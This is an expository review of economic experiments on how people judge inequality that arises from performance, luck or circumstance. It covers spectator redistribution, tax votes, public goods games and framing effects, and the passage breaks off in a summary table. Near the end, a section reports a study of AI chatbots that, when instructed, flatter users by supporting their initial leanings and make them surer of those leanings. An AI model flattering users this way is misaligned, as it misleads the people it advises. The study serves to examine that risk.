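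These spectators knew how the rates affected workers on average, but not what their own low-paid worker would have done for 50 cents. So Andre recruited new workers, who committed to how many tasks they would do at each rate before a lottery chose the rate. Some of the 945 spectators in this study learned that the low-paid worker would have matched the high-paid one at the higher rate. They gave that worker 9.7 percentage points more than spectators who learned that the worker would have done no more at the higher rate.

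Spectators who were not told whether the higher rate would have made a difference gave about as little as those who knew it would not have. If they had considered both possibilities equally likely and chosen the amount halfway between, they would have given about 5 points more. In effect, they assumed that the rate would have made no difference. Andre calls this a "burden of the doubt", because disadvantaged people can almost never prove what they would have done with better chances.

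Knowing what the low-paid worker would have done on equal terms changed only some spectators' choices. Using these cases, Andre estimated that 40 percent of people reward the work someone actually did. One of them explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Another 28 percent reward the work the person would have done on equal terms. Both groups are meritocrats, but they define merit differently. The rest were libertarians (16 percent) and egalitarians (15 percent).

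The share of each kind of meritocrat also depends on the setting. When the unequal rates had arisen unfairly, for instance because one worker had selfishly taken the high rate, more people rewarded what the worker would have done. More people also did so when they could hand out an unexpected 20-dollar bonus instead of changing what workers had already earned. Some people who seem to have a firm view about merit may therefore just be reluctant to take money away.

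Andre also put the racist-boss case to a separate sample, as one of three hypothetical stories. A white employee works hard and gets a 10,000-dollar bonus, while a Black employee does not try because the boss has never promoted an employee of colour. Respondents gave the Black employee 14 percent of the bonus on average, and about 28 percent if they knew that the employee would have worked equally hard under a fair boss. In another survey, 81 percent of those who read this story called the unequal circumstances unfair, but 96 percent thought it fair that the employees' different choices led to different outcomes.

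### The chance of a mistake and its size

Sometimes people see that one person has more than another but don't know who performed better, or whether the gap is due to performance or luck. Cappelen and colleagues model how a meritocrat might decide in such a case.

Let *p* be the probability that the higher earner performed better, and *f* the share of the money that the meritocrat thinks the better performer should get. If the meritocrat gives the higher earner a share *s*, the expected loss is

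*p* × |*s* − *f*|^*α* + (1 − *p*) × |*s* − (1 − *f*)|^*α*

The first term covers the case where the higher earner performed better, and the second covers the case where the other person did. Each term is the probability of that case multiplied by the size of the mistake to the power *α*. A mistake twice as large is twice as bad if *α* is 1 and four times as bad if *α* is 2. A high *α* describes someone who will accept a small mistake for sure to avoid the risk of a large one.

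In the example of the two workers and the 6 dollars, suppose there was a 25 percent chance that a lottery picked the winner and a 75 percent chance that performance did. A lottery picks the worse worker half the time, so there is a 12.5 percent chance that the better worker lost, and *p*, the chance that the better worker won, is 0.875. For a meritocrat who would give the better worker everything, *f* is 1. Leaving the split at 6–0 then carries a 12.5 percent chance of a 6-dollar mistake, while equalising guarantees a 3-dollar mistake.

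With *α* at 1, the expected losses are 0.75 and 3, so the meritocrat leaves the money alone. With *α* at 2, they are 4.5 and 9, and leaving it alone still beats equalising, though a split in between is better than either. With *α* at 4, they are 162 and 81, so equalising wins. For *f* = 1 and *α* above 1, the best split satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/(*α* − 1))

The table's middle column gives the winner's amount in this example. The last column gives the amount if the meritocrat misreads the 25 percent as the chance that the better worker lost.

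| *α* | Winner gets | Winner gets, with the odds misread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 2 | $5.25 | $4.50 |
| 2.5 | $4.71 | $4.05 |
| 4 | $3.94 | $3.54 |
| Extremely high | $3.00 | $3.00 |

All these people hold the same view of what someone deserves for their performance. If they had to vote for either 6–0 or 3–3 and judged the odds correctly, those with an *α* below 3 would vote for 6–0 and those above 3 for 3–3. An observer who saw only the votes could easily mistake the cautious meritocrats for egalitarians.

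To measure *α*, Cappelen and colleagues ran an experiment with 222 students at George Mason University in Virginia. The students added up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes. In each pair, one student earned 20 dollars and the other nothing, and either their scores or a coin toss decided who got the money. Each student then acted as a spectator for another pair and chose how to split the money for each of seven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, that performance had decided the outcome.

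The researchers counted 168 of the students, or 76 percent, as meritocrats, because they gave the higher earner more than half of the money when performance had certainly decided who earned more. These students redistributed an average of 11.5 percent of the money in that case and 47.4 percent when a coin toss had certainly decided. Their median *α* was 2.5, and two-thirds of them had an *α* above 2. They ranged from students who hardly reacted to doubt to students who equalised almost as soon as there was any. A student's *α* was not significantly related to the share that the student thought the better performer should get.

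The definition of a meritocrat here is broad enough to include libertarians. Cappelen and colleagues report similar results with other definitions, but the 76 percent is not comparable with the much lower share of meritocrats that Almås and colleagues found among Americans. Andre's two groups of meritocrats add up to 68 percent, and Andre suggests that merit counted for more in that study because spectators saw exactly how many tasks each worker had completed.

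Cappelen and colleagues included a similar question in their American and Norwegian surveys. In it, Andrew and Bob have done a job, and everyone agrees that the better performer should get a 200-dollar bonus. There is a 75 percent chance that Andrew did better. Only 15 percent of respondents gave Andrew the whole bonus, and respondents gave him 67 percent on average. A person with an *α* of about 2.5, which matches the students' median, would give him the same share.

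Americans gave Andrew 70 percent and Norwegians 64 percent. Norwegians also agreed much less that people with higher incomes have typically done a better job, averaging 3.3 out of 10 against 5.2 for Americans. So part of the difference between the two countries over redistribution may come from beliefs about the odds and from how people handle doubt. In both countries, conservatives treated income as a stronger sign of good work than liberals did.

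The students and survey respondents moved towards equality when they were unsure who had performed better. Andre's spectators were unsure what a worker would have done on equal terms, but they still went by the number of tasks completed. The difference may arise because Andre's spectators could see each worker's output, while the students had only a probability. People may rely on the most certain number they have, and a stated probability is easier to use than a guess about what might have happened. This is only a plausible explanation, because no experiment described here varied both kinds of information together.

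### Misjudging the odds

In most real cases, people have to work out the probability themselves. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied how well people do this. They recruited 1,170 participants from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations to divide 5-dollar prizes between workers who had encrypted words into numbers.

In an experiment by Preuss and colleagues, some spectators knew the chance that a coin flip had picked the winner. Others knew that each worker's score had been multiplied by a random number between 1 and 4, and that the higher result had won. A worker with 10 words and a multiplier of 3 would beat one with 20 words and a multiplier of 1.2, by 30 points to 24. The better performer was equally likely to have lost in the two conditions. Even so, spectators redistributed an average of 27.6 percent of the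 money with coin flips and 23.4 percent with multipliers.

The gap was widest when there was a 25 to 30 percent chance that the better performer had lost. Spectators then moved 34.5 percent of the prize with coin flips and 22.8 percent with multipliers. When the coin-flip chance was between 20 and 30 percent, as in the worked example, they moved 24 percent, which would leave the winner $4.56 of a $6 prize. This is close to the model's prediction for an *α* of 2.5. But spectators also moved 13 percent when performance had certainly decided the winner, so *α* can explain only part of the 24 percent.

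People misjudge multipliers because most workers perform at similar levels, so a slight edge decides many contests. Raising the difference between the multipliers from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance that the better performer loses from 0 to about 20 percent. After that the chance rises more slowly, and it can't exceed 50 percent, because half the time the better performer also has the higher multiplier. Spectators' redistribution instead rose steadily, by about 4 percentage points for every extra point of difference. They treated multipliers of 2 and 1 like multipliers of 3 and 2, although the better performer lost 46 percent of the time in the first case and 38 percent in the second.

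When Preuss and colleagues told spectators the probability directly, most of the gap disappeared, and it remained significant at only two of the twelve levels of luck tested. This is good evidence that the spectators had trouble with the inference. That may not be the whole explanation, since a 10-point rise in the chance that the better performer lost still increased redistribution by 5.2 points with coin flips but only 3.2 with multipliers. Some people may object less to unequal opportunity than to a lottery at the end.

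People can also make mistakes when they combine pieces of evidence. In *Fairness and limited information*, Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022) ask whether people are "Bayesian meritocrats", who update their beliefs correctly before applying their fairness view. Two common errors are neglecting a new signal and neglecting the base rate, which is how likely something was before the signal arrived.

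Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the winner of the $6 performed better. A supervisor who is right three times out of four then reports that the loser did better. The odds in the winner's favour were 9 to 1, and the report divides them by 3, leaving 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A meritocrat with an *α* of 2 who would give the better worker everything should now give the winner $4.50. Someone who neglects the report stays at 90 percent and gives $5.40. Someone who neglects the base rate relies on the report alone, puts the winner's chance at 25 percent and gives $1.50. All three have the same fairness view and the same attitude to mistakes, but the third gives the loser more than the winner.

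Rewards can also distort beliefs about the origin of inequality. In a large American survey experiment, *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) found that economic rewards changed people's beliefs about whether success depended on effort or luck, and that those beliefs affected how much inequality people accepted. Existing inequality may therefore help create the beliefs that justify it.

Many people also make little effort to find out. In two further versions of their experiment, Dong and colleagues told spectators that the workers might have had unequal opportunities. To learn whether they had, spectators had to find a particular number at least 20 times in a grid of 289 numbers. About half declined to try. Egalitarians and libertarians didn't need the answer to make their choice, but Dong and colleagues calculate that roughly 30 percent of all spectators were meritocrats who chose not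 to learn it. Spectators who stayed uninformed moved about as much money as those who found out.

### What a record of "who earned it" would need

A record that labelled each gap "performance" or "luck" would give the same label to three of Dong's versions, in which spectators moved 22, 29 and 34 percent of the money. To predict what people choose, it would need at least:

- what each person produced, and whether the work paid by the task or through a prize
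- what each person had to work with, such as training, available tasks and rates of pay
- what alternatives each person had, including ones that barely count as alternatives
- who did the work, if someone else received the money, and how the two were connected
- how any unequal circumstances arose

Some details seem to matter much less. In a contest, the record could leave out most information about the winning margin, and probably also how unpleasant the work was. Andre told some spectators that the workers had found the task exciting and others that they had found it tedious, and found no change in how many rewarded actual work.

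The record would also have to contain what the spectator knew, which may differ from what happened. For example, the fact that a low-paid worker would have worked three times as hard for better pay helps to predict the split only if the spectator knew it. People who saw two multipliers also chose differently from people who saw the odds that those multipliers implied. A system that inferred the true origin of every gap could therefore predict people's choices worse than one that reproduced their mistakes.

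Even then, people with the same information and the same fairness view would choose differently if they differed in *α*. A single choice isn't enough to identify a person's fairness view or *α*, because an equal split could come from an egalitarian or from a meritocrat who fears a large mistake. Telling them apart requires several choices by the same person at different odds, including at least one in which the person knows for certain who performed better.

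## Does the origin still matter when people vote with their own money at stake?

The origin of an inequality clearly affects the tax people want when they don't yet know how much they will earn. Once they know, most choose the tax that leaves them with the most money, and the origin matters less or not at all. Unlike the spectators in the previous two sections, voters usually have a stake in the result, so they may vote for a high tax because they want more money, fear bad luck or think it is fair.

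### What each voter stands to gain

Most laboratory experiments on redistribution use a simple tax. Everyone pays the same proportion *t* of their income into a pot, and everyone gets back an equal share of it. A person's income after tax is

(1 − *t*) × own income + *t* × average income of the group

*Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) takes this rule from a model by the economists Meltzer and Richard. A person's gain from the tax is *t* times the difference between the average income and their own. Suppose four people earn 2, 5, 7 and 18 dollars, an average of 8.

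| Income before tax | After a 25% tax | After a 50% tax | After a 100% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $3.50 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| $5 | $5.75 | $6.50 | $8.00 |
| $7 | $7.25 | $7.50 | $8.00 |
| $18 | $15.50 | $13.00 | $8.00 |

Three of the four gain from any tax, and they gain most at 100 percent. A majority can gain because one high income pulls the average above what most people earn. If everyone cares only about money, 100 percent beats no tax by three votes to one. But if a quarter of the pot is lost in redistribution, a full tax leaves everyone with 6 dollars, so the person who earned 7 votes against it and the vote is tied.

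If people vote before they know their incomes, a tax also works as insurance. When a lottery will assign the four incomes, each person's expected income is 8 dollars at any tax rate. The tax only reduces the risk, so anyone who dislikes risk should want a 100 percent tax. When a quiz will assign them, someone who feels sure of coming first expects 18 dollars and wants no tax. Switching from a lottery to a quiz can therefore lower the tax people choose even if nobody cares about fairness.

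People's views of fairness are harder to infer from their votes, because acting on those views can cost them money. A meritocrat who thinks the four people earned their incomes may want no tax. Voting that way costs the person with 7 dollars only 1 dollar, but the person with 2 dollars loses 6. If people weigh fairness against money, the origin of inequality should affect votes most among people with incomes near the average.

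### One tax, four origins

In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) asked 335 students at Brown University to choose a tax for groups of about twenty people. Incomes before tax ranged from 11 cents to 100 dollars, in the same proportions as incomes in the United States. These incomes depended on either a random draw, the average income of the area where a student's family had lived, a general knowledge quiz or the computer game Tetris.

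Every student first chose a tax for each of the four origins as an observer whose own pay did not depend on the redistribution. They then chose again as members of the group, without knowing their rank. In seven of the sixteen sessions, 147 students chose a third time after learning their rank. The organisers applied the choice of one student picked at random instead of holding a vote, so everyone had a reason to name the tax they wanted.

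The table shows the average tax as a percentage, with the median in brackets. The medians, and the averages in the last two columns, were calculated from the published distribution of choices.

| Origin of income | Observer | Own rank unknown | Own rank known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | 49 (50) | 55 (50) | 53 (50) |
| Home area | 45 (40) | 45 (40) | 53 (60) |
| Tetris | 38 (30) | 37 (30) | 56 (70) |
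| Quiz | 37 (30) | 40 (40) | 52 (50) |

As observers, the students behaved much like the spectators in earlier sections. They chose a tax about 12 percentage points lower when inequality came from quiz performance than when it came from a random draw. Men accounted for most of this difference. They chose an average tax of 48 percent for the random draw and 29 percent for the quiz, while women chose 52 and 48 percent.

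When the students had a stake but did not know their rank, the tax on random incomes rose by about 5 percentage points, which is consistent with wanting insurance against a low income. The tax on home-area incomes did not rise, probably because students could guess how their area compared with others. Students who expected one of the top two incomes chose an average tax of 3 percent, and those who expected one of the bottom three chose 76 percent.

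The students were also overconfident. On average, they expected to rank 1.5 places higher than they did. But confidence explains little of why they chose lower taxes for performance than for background. Students chose 8 points less tax for Tetris than for home area, and 4 points less for the quiz. After Durante and colleagues accounted for expected rank, the differences were about 7 and 4 points.

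Once the students knew their ranks, the effect of the origin disappeared. Those in the top half chose an average tax of 21 percent and those in the bottom half chose 83 percent. The small sample doesn't fully explain the missing effect, because the estimates are precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the one among observers. The medians in the last column are less reliable. About a third of the students chose no tax and two-fifths chose 100 percent, so a few people changing their minds could move the median a long way.

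The students had not become entirely selfish. Nearly a third of those who would have earned most with no tax chose some tax anyway, and students who had chosen high taxes as observers tended to do so again. Everyone made the three sets of choices in the same order, which is a weakness of the design. Some may have tried to look consistent, and others may have felt free to be selfish after choosing generously earlier.

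Durante and colleagues also estimated how much each motive counted. In their model, the value of a tax to a student is

*V* = (1 − *λ*) × [(1 − *γ*) × *E* − *γ* × *σ*] + *λ* × [*δ* × *L* + (1 − *δ*) × *T*]

Here *E* is the income the student expects, *σ* is how much that income could vary, *L* is the lowest income in the group and *T* is the group's total income. *λ* is the weight on other people, *γ* is the weight on risk, and *δ* is the weight on the lowest income relative to the total.

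Across all origins of income, a student's own income had 81 percent of the weight in their choices, risk 15 percent, the lowest income 3 percent and the total income 1 percent. The weight on the lowest income rose to 10 percent when incomes were based on chance or home area. When incomes were based on quiz or Tetris scores, Durante and colleagues could not distinguish students' concern for others from zero. When incomes were unearned, the average student would have given up 28 cents of an expected $19.80 to narrow the gap between the lowest and the average income by a tenth.

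Thirteen of the twenty incomes in the experiment were below the average, so if none of the tax money is lost, a majority gains from a high tax whether the incomes came from a lottery or a quiz. Votes from people who know their ranks could therefore look nearly the same in both cases, even if the same people would treat the two very differently as spectators. A system that learns from those votes could miss how much the origin matters to them.

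### Keeping the odds equal

In *Fairness, Risk Aversion and the Welfare State*, Krawczyk fixed everyone's chances in advance, because a quiz changes both what people expect to earn and what they think is fair. Each of the 184 participants in Amsterdam had a known chance, from 10 to 90 percent, of winning 30 euros, based on the height they had reported. They then chose how much of the prize each winner should share with a group of four.

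In half the sessions, a random draw picked two winners in each group. In the other half, a quiz picked them, but participants with a low chance of winning needed a higher score, so the odds were the same in both versions. Participants chose to share about 18 euros of each prize when the draw picked the winners and about 15 when the quiz did. The difference was significant on one statistical test and narrowly missed significance on another.

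Krawczyk's *A glimpse through the veil of ignorance* (2010) estimates the reduction at about 20 percent and reports that overconfidence cannot explain it. Sharing did not increase when the group members' chances were more unequal. This fits the evidence in the previous section that people often overlook unequal opportunities when judging results.

The role of fairness is harder to isolate in other experiments. In *Gender preference gaps and voting for redistribution*, Ranehill and Weber (2022) had 415 students in Zurich vote on a tax in groups of five before doing a decoding task. The median vote set each group's tax. Each correct answer paid either 10 units or a random number from 0 to 20. On average, the tax students chose in their first vote was 14 percentage points higher when pay was random. They may have wanted insurance against a bad draw, or thought that incomes that depended more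 on luck were less deserved.

Confidence had an effect of similar size. Students whose confidence in their own rank was one standard deviation higher voted for taxes about 14 points lower, even after Ranehill and Weber accounted for the students' actual performance.

### Votes by people who know their position

A more recent experiment found that the origin of the inequality changed real majority votes even though everyone knew their own position. Jiménez-Jiménez, Molis-Bañales and Solano-García (2025), in *Meritocracy and Income Redistribution*, put 300 people in Spain into groups of one high-paid member, who could earn 500 units a round, and two low-paid members, who could earn 100 each. Either an adding-up tournament or a random draw decided who got the high pay. In each of 15 rounds, the group chose between a 30 percent and a 60 percent tax by majority vote. The high-paid member could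 then pay a fee to hide 70 percent of their income from the tax.

| Fee for hiding income | High pay decided by | High-paid voting for the low tax | Low-paid voting for the low tax | Rounds in which the low tax won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 units | Tournament | 98% | 59% | 80% |
| 130 units | Random draw | 88% | 43% | 64% |
| 60 units | Tournament | 92% | 36% | 52% |
| 60 units | Random draw | 78% | 16% | 23% |

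The low-paid members had two of the three votes, and their support for the low tax was 16 to 20 points higher after a tournament. Jiménez-Jiménez and colleagues interpret this as greater acceptance of earned inequality.

But the low-paid members also had a financial reason to vote this way. If the high-paid member declared everything, a low-paid member ended the round with 140 units under the low tax and 180 under the high one. If the high-paid member hid income, the amounts were 105 and 110. How often the high-paid members hid income depended on both the tax and the origin. At the observed rates of hiding, the low tax was worth about 12 units more to a low-paid member in the tournament groups, while the high tax was worth 7 to 10 units more in the random groups.

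Self-interest could therefore explain some of the difference in votes, but probably not all of it, because when the fee was 130 units, the difference appeared in every round, including the first, before anyone had seen whether the high-paid members would hide their income.

The small amounts at stake may help explain why the origin mattered here but not to the Brown students who knew their ranks. A low-paid member typically gained or lost about 10 units out of 130 from the choice of tax, whereas a full tax could raise the poorest student's income from 11 cents to almost 20 dollars. Another laboratory study, *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, supports this explanation. Most of its participants wanted redistribution as insurance against bad luck, and the people who proposed taxes against their own financial interest were mainly those with the least to lose.

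In an earlier experiment by the Spanish team, people wanted less redistribution after a tournament only if the difference in pay was large enough. This result is harder to reconcile with the others. A larger difference usually makes it more expensive to act on fairness, but it may also make people think harder about who deserves what.

Tepe, Vanhuysse and Lutz also found both motives when groups of three voted on a flat tax. Self-interest mattered most, but groups chose lower taxes when a quiz had set the pay rates than when chance had. Voters reasoned about merit only once they had information. Czarnik (2006), however, reports in *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* that the vast majority of participants tended to abandon the fairness rule they had endorsed once their own money was at stake.

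### Luck to correct or property to respect?

In the dictator game, one person starts with money, either earned or assigned, and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. *Luck or merit? Inequality and punishment in a public goods game* (Chaudhuri, Claessens, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of such giving, by Hoffman and colleagues (1994) and by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), as finding that people are more attached to money they have earned and so less willing to share it.

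The difference mostly disappears in public goods games, where each player decides how much of an endowment to contribute to a common pot, and the organiser multiplies the pot and shares it equally. The AI discussed later learned its redistribution rule in a game of this kind. Andersson and colleagues report that Cherry, Kroll and Shogren (2005) found that unequal endowments lowered contributions whether or not players had earned them.

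Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this again with British adults, in groups where two players started with 80 tokens and two with 20. In some groups, performance on a coding task decided who got 80, and in others a random draw did. In a third set, players knew only that each method had a 50 percent chance of having been used. Poorer players contributed about 70 percent of their tokens in all three versions. Richer players contributed about 50 percent when the draw decided or the method was uncertain, and about 45 percent when performance decided, but the difference was not significant.

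The results may differ partly because a player who gives money away in a dictator game gets none of it back, while each token contributed to the public good returned half a token to every player, including the contributor. Players therefore had to think about what the others would do, and this may have mattered more to them than how they got their tokens.

The origin had more effect when groups could vote each round on a fine for tokens that players kept. A fine of 80 percent raised the average earnings of poorer players from under 60 tokens to about 82, whatever the origin of the endowments. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that poorer players voted for harsh fines mainly when luck had made them poor. Their evidence is thin, because the average fine poorer players voted for was 42 percent after a random draw and 39 percent after the coding task. Poorer players' votes differed significantly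 from richer players' votes only after the draw, but a significant gap in one version and not in the other doesn't show that the two versions differ.

The contributions are better evidence. When the fine was too low to discourage anyone from keeping tokens, poorer players contributed 62 percent after a random draw and 78 percent after the coding task, a significant difference. They seem to have been less willing to cooperate with people who had simply been lucky.

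These experiments suggest that people treat an assigned position as luck when they judge it from outside, and more like property when they hold it themselves. The Brown students, as observers, taxed home-area incomes almost as heavily as random ones, but players who drew 80 tokens at random contributed about as much as players who had earned them. The dictator games show that people are still less attached to assigned money than to earned money. The results of Charité and colleagues suggest that outsiders may respect this attachment more when the holder is counting on the money.

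A person's position also affects whether they want an assigned inequality corrected. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes a study in which 138 people voted on rewards for different ranks in a simulated society, before and after a game of chance gave them a rank. Before the game, they preferred a distribution that favoured the top. Afterwards, people at the top were content with it and people at the bottom wanted more equality, although everyone knew the ranks were random.

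### Winners who take credit

People can also protect their position by changing how they explain it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Wiese, Powdthavee and colleagues (2023) paired 1,986 people, and chance determined which partner's performance counted towards winning. The better the winners had performed, the less they gave to their partners, even though equally good work by a partner might not have counted.

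Winners gave more when performance was visible, which suggests that they had given themselves too much credit when it was hidden. Even without self-deception, a winner who had done well but could not see the partner's score might reasonably guess that the partner had done worse. But if winners had been guessing without bias, more information should not have made them much more generous on average. The previous section gives a reason to expect them to give less, since meritocrats who are unsure who performed better tend to move towards an equal split. Seeing a partner's work may also have made winners more sympathetic.

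In the uncertain version of the public goods game, poorer players behaved much as they did when they knew that performance had decided who got more tokens. Chaudhuri and colleagues had expected both groups to choose the convenient explanation, with richer players assuming they had earned their tokens and poorer players assuming they had been unlucky. A 50 percent chance that the inequality was earned seems to have been enough for poorer players to treat it as earned. If people outside the laboratory react the same way, a system that only partly rewards performance could receive much of the acceptance that a fully merit-based one would.

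Self-interest can even affect which origin of inequality people choose. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) repeats an experiment in which people vote on whether performance or a lottery decides who gets a bonus. In the original experiment (Hoelzl and Rustichini, 2005), most participants apparently expected to do worse than others when the task was difficult and money was at stake. People who expect to lose a contest have better odds in a lottery, so their votes against rewarding performance may not show whether they think performance deserves a reward.

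## Do people judge the same inequality differently when it is framed differently?

People judge the same inequality differently when the wording, defaults, menu or order changes, even if the payoffs and the origin of the inequality stay the same. American spectators left more of a lottery prize with the winner when the screen included the option "I do not want to redistribute", although they could have left the money alone without it. This small change to the menu had nearly as large an effect as the origin of the inequality. A system that learns from people's choices therefore also learns from how the question was framed.

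### An option to leave the money alone

Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, recruited 206 American spectators on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each spectator judged a pair of workers who had spent ten minutes on a word task and then chosen a 50 percent chance of $4 over a guaranteed $1.40. One worker had won the $4 and the other had received nothing.

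About half the spectators typed how much of the $4 to give the loser. The others first had to choose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and those who wanted to redistribute then entered an amount in the same box. Both groups could reach exactly the same outcomes.

| Spectator's choice | Box only | Extra question first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the winner everything | 12.3% | 38.0% |
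| Gave the loser less than half | 30.2% | 25.0% |
| Split equally | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Gave the loser more than half, but not all | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Gave the loser everything | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Average amount moved | $1.69 | $1.02 |
| Average Gini | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The extra question raised the Gini by 0.14. The sample was small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.26. An earlier pilot with slightly different instructions produced a similar drop in the amount moved, from $1.57 to $0.86.

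Almost none of the 12 people who typed the full $4 gave a reason that explained the choice, and some may have thought the box asked for the winner's amount. If all 12 had meant to leave the winner everything, the extra question would have raised the share who did so from about 24 to 39 percent, a smaller but still large increase. The Gini would not change, because giving the loser everything is as unequal as giving the winner everything.

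These 12 people matter more for a majority vote. With the box alone, 58 percent of spectators moved at least half the money, compared with 37 percent after the extra question. The median spectator split the money equally in the first version and left the winner with more in the second. But if the 12 misread the box, only 46 percent wanted to move at least half with the box alone, so a majority wanted to move less than half in both versions.

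Telle and Tjøtta asked the spectators for their reasons, and two students who did not know about the two versions sorted the answers. The share who appealed to the rules, for instance by saying that both workers had taken the gamble or that it wasn't their place to interfere, rose from about 11 to about 33 percent. The option may have made leaving the money alone look respectable, let people avoid the decision, given them a clue about what the researchers expected, or saved them time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

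The result supports the suspicion, raised earlier about Chinese spectators, that some people who look like libertarians just prefer not to interfere. On the other hand, spectators who see only a box for moving money may feel that the task is to move some. Neither version clearly shows what people really think. Both workers had also chosen to gamble, which gave spectators more reason to respect the outcome than they would have after a lottery nobody chose.

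### Equal money or equal tokens

People's answers can also change when a question names one part of what others receive. In *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2020) had 400 online workers adjust the pay of two other people, who held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. The workers knew that chance had decided who held what. In each decision they had to take away 80 cents in total, either 40 cents from each person or 60 from one and 20 from the other. Sometimes they took it in small tokens and sometimes in large ones.

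In one case, both people started with $2.80 but in different mixtures:

| | First person | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 140 small, 70 large: $2.80 | 100 small, 90 large: $2.80 |
| Take 40 small tokens from each | 100 small, 70 large: $2.40 | 60 small, 90 large: $2.40 |
| Equalise the small tokens | 80 small, 70 large: $2.20 | 80 small, 90 large: $2.60 |
| Equalise the large tokens | 140 small, 60 large: $2.60 | 100 small, 60 large: $2.20 |

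Someone who cares about equal pay should take 40 cents from each person, whichever token the question is about. Equalising only the tokens in question creates a 40-cent gap in total pay, which favours the second person in one version and the first person in the other. Exley and Kessler call equalising only those tokens narrow equity. Subjects chose narrow equity over equal total pay in 28 to 48 percent of decisions, depending on the starting positions.

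Confusion is unlikely to explain this pattern. Subjects had to pass comprehension questions, and the pattern held when the study tested cognitive ability and raised the stakes. When the two people started with identical holdings, 91 percent of choices kept them equal. Subjects could have followed an easy rule by taking the same amount from both people every time, but only 10 percent did. Exley and Kessler suggest that many people simplify a decision by applying their idea of fairness to the part they can control.

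In the experiments, narrow equity was no less common when subjects added tokens than when they took them away, so it doesn't depend on whether the choice involves gains or losses. (This tests how often people equalise the wrong thing, and gives little evidence about whether they accept larger gaps in gains than in losses.) It also doesn't come from asking each person many questions. Every subject made 26 decisions, 13 with each token, but the pattern was already there in the first 13. The repeated decisions in the Cornell study by Preuss and colleagues suggested the same conclusion.

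When subjects divided both time and money, they were more likely to equalise only the time than only the money. Exley and Kessler (2024) extended the work to more realistic decisions, including ones about taxes. An employer who asks staff how to divide a bonus may get a different answer from one who asks about total pay, even if both questions lead to the same pay packets. An AI system that learned from the answers about bonuses might equalise bonuses between people whose salaries differ.

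### Which unfairness people would rather allow

Some menus contain no option that a meritocrat would call fair. Suppose two workers complete 40 tasks each, a third completes 20, and the organiser can give a bonus to at most one of them. If one of the two more productive workers gets it, the other gets less for the same work, which is unfair inequality. If nobody gets it, those two earn no more than the third, which is unfair equality.

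In a large American experiment, *What is fair?* (Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz, 2024) studied whether people put correcting unfair inequality or correcting unfair equality first when they could not do both. People differed widely, and Republican supporters were more likely to put higher pay for higher performance first. Participants also gave up substantial amounts of their own money to get their preferred principle, which suggests that they held it firmly. Dwenger and colleagues have since registered another experiment, *Fair versus Unfair Inequality* (2026), to measure how much people would pay for each principle.

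Limiting the splits people can choose from changes the available outcomes, so people have good reason to respond to it, but their response can look like a framing effect in the data. For example, two meritocrats who would agree on a split if they could choose any amounts may vote against each other when the only options are 6–0 and 3–3, because one minds an unfairly equal split more and the other minds too large a reward more.

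### Advice from a chatbot

People increasingly discuss decisions with AI systems before making them, and the systems may tell them what they want to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how such conversations affect choices. About 1,500 Americans each made 10 of 30 decisions that economists often study. In one, participants could move up to $1.50 from the winner of a letter-copying contest, who had $3, to the loser, who had nothing. There was a 75 percent chance that performance had decided the winner and a 25 percent chance that a coin flip had.

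Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the loser more or less. For some decisions, they then chose immediately. For others, they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot either behaved much like ordinary consumer chatbots or had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that, without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, by lowering the choices of those leaning towards the higher option by 0.11 and raising those of the others by 0.10.

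Yet on average, 62 percent of the considerations this chatbot raised supported people's initial leanings. The likely explanation is that the other 38 percent included points people had overlooked, and these changed more minds than the agreement did. After talking to the chatbot, participants also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent wrongly predicted that the conversations would push people further apart.

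With the extra instruction, the supporting share rose to 77 percent and nearly all of the convergence disappeared. The gap between the two sides was only 0.03 smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot did not widen the gap in choices, but it did make participants surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards. They also rated this chatbot as slightly less useful.

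The evidence on fairness is weaker. Only about 500 people made each decision, spread over the three conditions, which is too few for a precise estimate of the effect on the contest prize alone. Across the eight decisions with a moral or social side, including the contest, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. The reduction was 0.16 for the other decisions, but the difference between the two groups of decisions was not significant either. (Both figures replace the choice with people's stated certainty in the three yes-or-no decisions, which lowers the overall reduction to 0.14.)

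In the moral decisions, the more sycophantic chatbot moved people who already leaned towards the higher option, usually the more generous or cooperative one, a further 0.14 standard deviations in that direction. It had no significant effect on people who leaned the other way. If this holds for redistribution, agreeable advice would raise the average amount people redistribute. However, this is one result among many comparisons, and another study would need to replicate it.

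### How the effects compare in size

The table shows the main effects on a common scale. The standard deviations in the first two rows are rough calculations from the published distribution of choices and the published standard errors.

| Change | Effect on the Gini | Effect in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance instead of a lottery, United States | +0.20 | about +0.45 |
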